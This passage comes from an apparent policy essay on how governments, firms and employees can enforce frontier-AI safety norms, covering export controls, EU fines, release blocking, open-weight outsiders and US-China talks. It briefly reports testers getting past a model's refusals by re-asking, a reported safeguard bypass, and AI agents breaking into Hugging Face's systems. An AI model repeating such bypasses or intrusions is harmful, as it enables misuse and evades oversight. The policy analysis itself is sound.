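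Export controls also cost the exporting country money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US government restricted sales of a chip the company had designed for China. That August, the Trump administration agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Foreign developers have less reason to change their behaviour if they expect the US government to sell exemptions.

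A ban on new chips works slowly because a developer keeps the ones it already has. If its competitors double their computing power every year while it can't buy any more, it will have 8% less than they do after six weeks and 75% less after two years. The ban could gradually weaken a developer that defied a treaty for years, but it couldn't stop one from releasing a dangerous model next month.

Cloud companies could suspend a developer's account within hours. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month. A frontier developer would find it harder than Parler did to move, since few providers have tens of thousands of spare chips. The threat would be much weaker against Google, Meta and xAI,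 which run their own data centres.

Parler was also a small customer. A cloud provider that cut off a frontier developer could lose billions of dollars a year in sales, and it might own part of the company it was punishing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. All three providers also build competing models, so a suspension on safety grounds could look like an attack on a rival. A government could avoid this conflict of interest by making the decision itself. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models, which would at least let officials know whom they could cut off.

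### Access to a large market

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses to let officials evaluate a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

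Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $65 billion releases a model six weeks ahead of its competitors by skipping a risk assessment that the Act requires. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.95 billion. The value of the lead depends on how many customers the developer wins during those six weeks and how long they stay. If those customers add 10% to its sales, or $6.5 billion a year, and half of this remains after the cost of serving them, the lead is worth $3.25 billion for each year they stay.

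| How long the new customers stay | Value of the lead | Value after the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | $0.38 billion | –$1.58 billion |
| 6 months | $1.63 billion | –$0.33 billion |
| 1 year | $3.25 billion | $1.30 billion |
| 2 years | $6.50 billion | $4.55 billion |

If the customers stay for more than about 31 weeks, the developer gains more than it loses, even if it is certain to pay the maximum fine. With an even chance of paying it, the break-even point falls to about 16 weeks. Both figures assume that the lead adds 10% to sales. If it added only 5%, a developer certain to be fined would need the customers to stay for 62 weeks to break even. The developer may also care about its share price. If investors valued it at $1 trillion, a lead that raised its value by 0.2% would be worth as much as the fine.

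The maximum fine is even smaller relative to a fast-growing company's current sales, because the Commission uses turnover from the preceding financial year. A developer that had grown from $20 billion to $65 billion in a year could be fined at most $600 million. The maximum is much higher for companies that belong to large groups because, as the law firm Freshfields notes, the turnover of the whole group counts. Google's parent, Alphabet, had sales of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be about $12 billion.

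Before fining a company, the European Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect companies from careless decisions, but they also give a developer plenty of time to profit from its lead over competitors.

Losing the European market could cost a developer far more than a fine. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe provided a fifth of the $65 billion and the same half remained after costs, a 16-week withdrawal would cost as much as the maximum fine, and the loss would grow until the developer complied.

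Italy has shown that a threat of this kind can work. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. But these changes cost OpenAI little, and it might have held out longer against an order to delay a model everywhere.

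Italian users lost access to ChatGPT in the meantime, and regulators in a larger market would also have to consider retaliation from the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if he thought their digital rules discriminated against American companies. The EU's leverage over American developers therefore depends partly on how much it needs American chips.

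### Power to block a release

A government that can block a release doesn't have to guess how large a fine would deter the developer. The United States already has some of this power through export law, which it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export controls on AI models instead of chips. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

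The government got much of what it wanted in less than three weeks. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with officials on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these promises in a letter ending the controls. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI complied but objected to such requests as a long-term arrangement. A request may have been enough because OpenAI had just watched officials take a competitor's models off the market.

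It is harder to tell whether the order made anyone safer. Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells competing models, so its report needed an independent check. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, noted that the Commerce Department never explained its decision. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products also lost access to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such businesses might need their own controls to keep foreign employees, and software acting for those employees, from accessing a restricted model.

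Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanies Amodei's essay of the same name, proposes a law to replace this kind of improvisation. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and could fine developers a share of their worldwide revenue that rose with each breach. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Amodei would limit the blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism. He has an obvious interest in keeping the power narrow, but after June other developers could reasonably want the same limits.

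### Government purchasing

Any government can refuse to buy from developers that ignore a norm, often without passing a new law. A government loses little by refusing if a competitor sells a similar model. But the contracts are small compared with a frontier developer's other sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about 0.3% of annual sales for a company that sells $65 billion a year.

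A government can also use its purchases to weaken a safety norm. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which can discourage other military suppliers from using its models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it could buy from other companies, and Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI out of the disputed work.

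### Liability and insurance

People harmed by a model can often sue its developer without waiting for a new body. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. OpenAI also faced bad publicity, so the lawsuit may be only part of the reason it did so. Both cases had identifiable victims and records of what had happened, which a case over an AI-assisted cyberattack might lack.

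Where a disaster would cost more than its developer could pay, compulsory insurance would give the developer another reason to spend money on safety beforehand. Suppose an insurer must cover a loss of $10 billion and puts the chance of that loss at 1% a year. It would need a premium of at least $100 million a year. If an audit persuaded the insurer that the chance was only 0.5%, the premium could fall by $50 million, so the developer would have good reason to pay $20 million for the audit.

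Insurers, however, have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them set prices. A single flaw could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some business policies. If insurers won't sell the cover, a law that requires it effectively bans the product unless the government provides the insurance itself.

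International bodies can use insurance too. Under a treaty first agreed in 1969, tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance against spills. Member countries demand proof of it from tankers entering their ports, even when the ship's own country hasn't joined the treaty. An AI treaty could similarly require proof of insurance from any developer selling in a member country. The rule would mainly catch companies with paying customers, because an open-weight model on someone's laptop is harder to find than a tanker.

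### Expulsion and publicity

An industry body can expel a member, but expulsion takes away only what the body provides. The Frontier Model Forum could stop warning a former member about new attacks, but this would also leave that company's customers less safe. The remaining members would lose the company's fees and anything it knew about threats.

Exclusion is much more damaging when those imposing it control something everyone needs. Web browsers accept a website's identity only if a certificate company they trust has confirmed it. In 2017 Google announced that its browser, Chrome, would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, which it accused of issuing many of them improperly. Within months, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business. An AI body would have similar power if insurers, cloud providers and large customers dealt only with developers it had certified. Each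 would need to decide this separately, since a joint boycott could break antitrust law.

Anyone who knows of a breach can publicise it, which can put pressure on any developer that cares about its reputation. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice within days. In a similar campaign in 2026, Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, published an employment contract that banned criticism for life. The company is now looking to change such contracts, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

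Changing a contract costs a developer very little, but a long delay to a model can cost it a great deal. Developers don't always make even the cheap changes, and some still haven't published the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. Publicity seems to work best when it reaches people the company needs, such as researchers it hopes to hire.

### Employees as leverage

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

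The episode is poor evidence that employees will enforce safety norms. OpenAI's employees defeated a non-profit board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, though the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not a safety breach. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees who own shares may have a lot to lose from a long safety delay.

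The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they made no threats and did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

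Amodei signed the statement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so employees were hardly pressuring management by signing. It has also led to little government action. The White House Accord, which followed two months later, contained no commitment to pacing. But the signatories learned how many people at competing companies shared their concern, which they would need to know before organising anything riskier.

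### Why a walkout may only move the work

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. Employees who walk out of one company face the same problem. Suppose three developers have 1,000 researchers each, and 400 resign from one of them over safety. If 300 of those take jobs at the other two, their old employer loses 40% of its researchers, but the total across the three companies falls by only about 3%, from 3,000 to 2,900. Their old employer also loses the people most likely to object next time.

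In 2018, Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and got the company to announce that June that it wouldn't renew the contract. Stopping their own company from doing something they thought wrong may have been all that many of them wanted, but Palantir and other contractors carried on the work for the Pentagon.

If 400 researchers stopped work at all three developers, total research staff would fall by 40% and no company would gain on another. Each group would need to believe that the others would join in. They could promise to stop once enough people at every company had made the same promise, much as a treaty can take effect only after a minimum number of members join. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a small step toward this in an open letter described by TechRadar. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing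 companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

A joint stoppage would still leave out developers whose employees couldn't safely take part, including those in China. British law also bans strikes in support of workers at another company, so each British workforce would need its own dispute. Unions in other industries have organised across borders, but frontier AI researchers have barely begun to organise within a single company.

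AI workers' bargaining power may not last. Liguori told Steinhorn that developers couldn't withstand a strike because models such as Gemini and Claude need constant maintenance. But Anthropic has reported that its models already write most of its code, and DeepMind's organisers want a union before management can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

### Whether employees can bargain over safety

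DeepMind's London employees have come closer to unionising than staff at any other frontier developer. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Google refused but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according to AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes, to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of employees involved at about 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200.

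Google DeepMind staff seeking union recognition are mainly concerned about military use of the company's technology, particularly by Israel, and want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google DeepMind has argued that a union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, and the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, supports this. If a majority of those voting back the unions, Google will have to negotiate with them over those three subjects, but it won't have to discuss which contracts it accepts or how it tests its models.

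The *Employment Relations Act 1999* lets Google and a union agree to discuss additional subjects. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) lists the allocation of work among the matters a collective agreement can cover, which might include a right to refuse certain projects. However, most British collective agreements are binding "in honour only", so if Google broke one, the union could strike but usually couldn't sue. A strike has legal protection only if it is mainly about matters such as working conditions, so a strike over a company's general safety policy would be risky.

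American law helps employees even less. Jacki Silbermann, then a student at Harvard Law School, explained that the Supreme Court doesn't make employers bargain over business decisions that don't affect the material conditions of the job. She thought that walkouts over a product's effect on society were almost certainly unprotected too, so a company could dismiss the people who took part. OnLabor (2021), describing a memorandum from the national labour regulator, noted that federal labour law doesn't forbid employees to stop work. But the law won't help them make social responsibility part of a collective agreement.

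Legislators could let unions bargain over any subject. AI researchers might benefit because they are scarce, though OnLabor pointed out that weak unions would gain little. Safety researchers with good offers elsewhere can already negotiate individually, and a company that wants to hire them may agree to conditions that no law requires.

Employees could help a regulator more by reporting breaches than by striking, because they see breaches that outsiders can't. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, according to The Hill. Legal protection for whistleblowers, like that given to safety staff by SB 53, could therefore help a regulator catch more breaches.

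### Who can use each form of leverage

In the table, a national body means a national government or an organisation it backs, and the EU is in the same column. An international body usually has to persuade its members to act.

| Leverage | One company | A US state | A national body | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | Suppliers such as Nvidia and ASML can refuse a sale | Little | Strong where the suppliers are based | Through members' export rules |
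| Cloud computing | Providers can suspend a customer | Some, over data centres in the state | Can order providers to cut off a developer, if the law allows | Through members' laws |
| Access to a market | Large customers can insist on an audit | Some, in a big state such as California | Strong in the US, the EU and China | Strong if members exclude uncertified developers |
| Blocking a release | Its own models only | Not under SB 53 | Yes, as the US did in June 2026 | Only if a treaty grants the power |
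| Government purchasing | None | State contracts | National contracts, including military ones | Members can agree on common conditions |
| Liability and insurance | Insurers can set conditions for cover | State courts and insurance law | National courts and compulsory insurance | A treaty can require insurance |
| Expulsion | Only jointly with other members | Can make membership a condition of doing business, if federal law allows | Strong if the law makes membership compulsory | Can suspend a country |
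| Publicity | Can report a rival or a supplier | Can publish incidents and sue | Can investigate and publish findings | Can publish inspection results |
| Employees | Can promise them a right to refuse work | Can protect whistleblowers | Can also widen bargaining rights | Can offer a confidential channel for reports |

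## Developers and countries that stay outside

Governments, suppliers and employees can put pressure on a developer only if they have leverage over it. An agreement among frontier developers can leave out a rival in the same country, a developer that moves somewhere with laxer rules, a company that publishes its models' weights, or a rival state with its own developers. A body that covered more countries would help much more with some of these outsiders than with others.

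### Rivals in the same country

Meta is probably the most important American outsider. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, and the founders of the Standards Authority don't expect to include Meta in their first evaluations.

Meta is close behind OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, scored almost 158. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Meta was a little over two months behind OpenAI, though this is only a rough estimate because the margins of error are larger than the difference between the two scores.

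Congress could bind Meta without any other country's help, so an international body would add little here. California's SB 53 already applies to large developers whether or not they have joined a voluntary coalition.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

Developers often warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed after the Act became law and has opened offices in several EU countries. In August 2024 the company told Senator Wiener that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The governor vetoed the bill, so that prediction was never tested.

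Companies have gone further by withholding or delaying products in the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle both images and text, because EU regulation was unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing EU competition rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information.

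These companies were mostly responding to privacy and competition law, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how developers would react to a rule about dangerous models. But it suggests that a company would rather give up some sales in a strict country than move its headquarters. Europeans went without the products for a while, but the same models were available elsewhere, so any danger they posed to the rest of the world remained.

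Some moves have involved smaller companies or only part of a company's work. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, when American restrictions were making it harder for Chinese AI companies to attract investment. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export law, so the move had not entirely freed Manus from Chinese oversight. In 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres, without moving their headquarters, to use chips that American export controls kept out of China.

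A rule tied to the place of training is easier to avoid than one tied to the place of sale. A wider body would help a lot with companies that move, even if it didn't include every country. If the main markets accepted only models from countries with adequate regulators, as Trager and colleagues proposed, a developer would gain little by moving to a country without one.

### Models that anyone can download

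Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the model's weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model before then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write software exploits or attack a simulated company network, which had no active defenders. The network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

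A closed developer that discovers misuse can ban the user, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can also train the published model not to refuse requests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

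Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

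An open-weight publisher outside an agreement reduces what the agreement's members gain from holding back. If members delay a model to keep its hacking abilities from criminals, most of the benefit ends when an outsider publishes a model with the same abilities. The members give up just as much by delaying but get only a few months of protection.

Published weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's head, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. Delangue's argument is strongest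 for organisations with engineers like his.

A wider body could restrict an open-weight model only if it acted before publication and its members included the publisher's home country, which is China for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. After publication, members could forbid cloud companies to host the model, which would inconvenience businesses that wanted to use it but wouldn't stop a criminal from running a copy on rented or stolen machines. In the United States, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

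An agreement to restrict open-weight models would be easier to police than one to restrict training, because a government can hide a training run but a developer can't secretly publish a model for everyone to download. If countries agreed not to allow publication of models above a certain score on hacking tests, they would usually notice a breach within days, without inspectors. They couldn't undo the release, though, so the penalty would have to be large enough to deter it.

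### How far behind the outsiders are

The members of an agreement can slow down for longer without losing their lead if outsiders are further behind. Researchers have measured this gap in several ways.

| Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and leading American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and leading closed models from January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
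| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, April 2026, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, mid-2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. In hacking, they were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, and AISI's later figure showed a clear improvement. But in general ability, Epoch AI had earlier found them only three months behind, and that gap was slightly wider in 2026.

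The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI put it eight months behind, using some unpublished tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained for. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to lead in AI, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models* also found that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. But it warned that private testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

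Some reports have found almost no gap. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference, taken from Stanford University's AI Index, but a difference in scores doesn't measure how long the weaker developer will need to catch up. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead after it did very well at designing web pages and apps. A week later, the British and American testers found it far behind at hacking. Both results can be right, because a developer may catch up in one skill long before another.

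The four-month figure for open models means that they match closed models from about four months ago, not that they could reach today's frontier in four months, because closed developers have since released better models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this distinction using a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. In Epoch AI's comparison, the average difference was 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain that much. If the leaders stopped today, seven months may be a better estimate of their head start than four.

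### How long a pause can last

Four months is still a useful cautious assumption. Let *G* be the members' lead in months, *m* their speed during a slowdown and *r* the outsiders' speed, both as a share of the normal pace. The lead lasts

T = G/(r − m)

months. If the members stop completely and the outsiders carry on as usual, a four-month lead is gone after 4/(1 − 0) = 4 months. If the members continue at half speed, it lasts 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 months, during which they make four months' worth of progress.

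Either way, the members gain only four months, because outsiders who keep up their usual pace will reach any given level of capability four months after the members would have reached it without slowing down. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically dangerous. Neither four months nor CAISI's figure of eight months is enough for that unless the outsiders slow down as well.

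They might, because they learn from the leaders. They can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, or copy methods that its developer has published. As they approach the best available model, they have less to learn from it. Suppose a share *s* of their normal pace comes from their own work, and the rest depends on the lead and falls in proportion to it. After a complete stop by the members, the lead then lasts

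T = G × ln(1/s)/(1 − s)

months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of the outsiders' pace that comes from their own work | How long a four-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| All of it | 4 months |
| Half | 5.5 months |
| A fifth | 8 months |
| A tenth | 10.2 months |

A partial slowdown could last much longer. If members continued at half speed and only a fifth of outsiders' pace came from their own work, the lead would shrink towards 1.5 months and stay there. In this model, outsiders can't overtake members who move at least as fast as the outsiders could alone. But nobody has a reliable estimate of *s*, the share of outsiders' pace that comes from their own work, and it is unlikely to be tiny, since Chinese developers publish original research.

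The members could also keep training models but stop releasing them. Outsiders would then have nothing new to copy, and the members would keep their lead. This would protect the public from misuse of the new models, but not from accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

Developers may already have better models than the ones they have released, so their true lead could be longer than these measurements suggest. But a group of developers that stops can use only its lead over the nearest developer outside the group. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped while Meta carried on, their lead of about two months over Meta would matter more than their lead over any Chinese developer. They would need to bind their American rivals too before they could use their full lead over China.

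### What China asks for

Chinese officials say they want international governance of AI, mainly through the United Nations. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September 2026, when a foreign reporter asked whether China was giving up its broad approach, which included ethical guidelines, for a narrower American one based on safety and warnings. Guo didn't accept that China had changed its position, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), and said it would also keep talking to the United States. *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that he called the talks an important way to make AI benefit everyone.

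China objects most strongly to groups that leave it out. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed drawing ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive circles, according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Three days earlier, foreign minister Wang Yi had asked for more cooperation with the United States on technology and AI. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reported that he also opposed treating such matters too much as security questions.

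China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The reporter who questioned Guo said that China had recently set up an international organisation for AI cooperation. An action plan published alongside Li's proposal encouraged open-source development, which would be hard to reconcile with a limit on open weights.

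These positions suit China's interests. The UN gives it a veto in the Security Council, and ending closed groups would give it better access to chips. But the positions also show what kind of body China might join. Amodei's plan for coordination among democracies resembles what Mao objected to. China would be more likely to accept rules that it had helped to write. It has said little publicly about inspectors, thresholds or penalties, so it isn't clear that it would accept enforcement from any body.

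If China agreed to a rule, it could probably enforce it at home. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. Officials have mostly used these assessments to control chatbot output, but they could also use them to test a model's hacking ability before a developer such as Moonshot published it.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to regular talks on AI when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House's announcement, which used President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise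 nearly match. Under both, the countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. In Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry says it respects the American wording but stops short of adopting it.

Before the summit, officials had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

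Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new promise is broader, at least as Bessent described it, but it would be very hard to check. The governments scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November, under Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

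Ten days before that date, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's standard but might not meet Chan's.

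Triolo also points out that each government would first need to make its own developers report serious incidents. California's reports go to a state office that has no role in talks with Beijing. Even through a well-run channel, governments can't share what a developer hasn't yet discovered, and OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack. Governments may also refuse to talk when they most need to. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

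### Whether rivalry rules out restraint

On one reading, this rivalry makes restraint futile. If each government thinks AI will decide which country is more powerful, a government that pauses gives its opponent several months of progress and gets nothing in return. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

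The other reading is based on dangers that would hurt both countries, whichever was ahead. An AI agent that escapes from a Californian data centre could break into a Chinese hospital, and a criminal with a Chinese open-weight model could attack an American hospital. The two governments would give up little by warning each other, and neither would have to slow its own developers. McGuire himself thinks talks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

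The hopeful and sceptical readings mostly concern different agreements. The alert channel supports the hopeful reading, although nobody has shown that the channel works. The sceptics have the better evidence on pacing so far, because neither government's published account of the talks includes any limit on training.

A rule against publishing the most dangerous weights falls between these cases. The United States and China would both benefit, and each could easily check whether the other complied. But Chinese companies use open weights to win customers abroad, so China would give up more and would probably want something in exchange, such as easier access to chips. American officials would then have to decide whether keeping criminals from getting those models was worth a smaller lead over China.

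## How bodies handle different laws in different places

The United States, China and the EU regulate AI differently, and three American states have their own frontier AI laws. A body that covers several of these places can replace their laws with a single rule, or leave the laws in place and help developers and regulators work with the differences. Bodies use five main methods, and most combine two or more.

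### Five methods

A uniform rule applies the same text in every member country. The EU's AI Act, for example, binds companies in all 27 countries without each parliament passing its own version. But the members must settle on one level of strictness, and a mistake applies everywhere until they agree to correct it. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the Act's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the resulting duties. Their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

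A common minimum binds every member but lets each pass stricter laws, so a strict country can join without weakening its own, and members can still experiment. However, companies have to follow several laws, and negotiators tend to set the minimum at what the least willing member will accept.

Under mutual recognition, each place accepts compliance with the other's rules as compliance with its own. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany couldn't keep out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing too little alcohol, because it was legal in France and Germany had no good reason to ban it. Companies may respond to mutual recognition by seeking approval wherever it is easiest. If one country tests AI models for two weeks, another tests them for eight, and each accepts the other's certificate, developers will go to the first country to avoid the longer test.

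Governments can also share technical tests and attach their own legal consequences to the results. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods. A manufacturer can test a chemical once and send the results to many regulators. One may ban the chemical while another allows it, so countries can cooperate even when they disagree about how much risk to accept. But a test result changes nothing in a country with no law requiring a response to it, and any danger the shared test misses will be missed by every member that relies on it.

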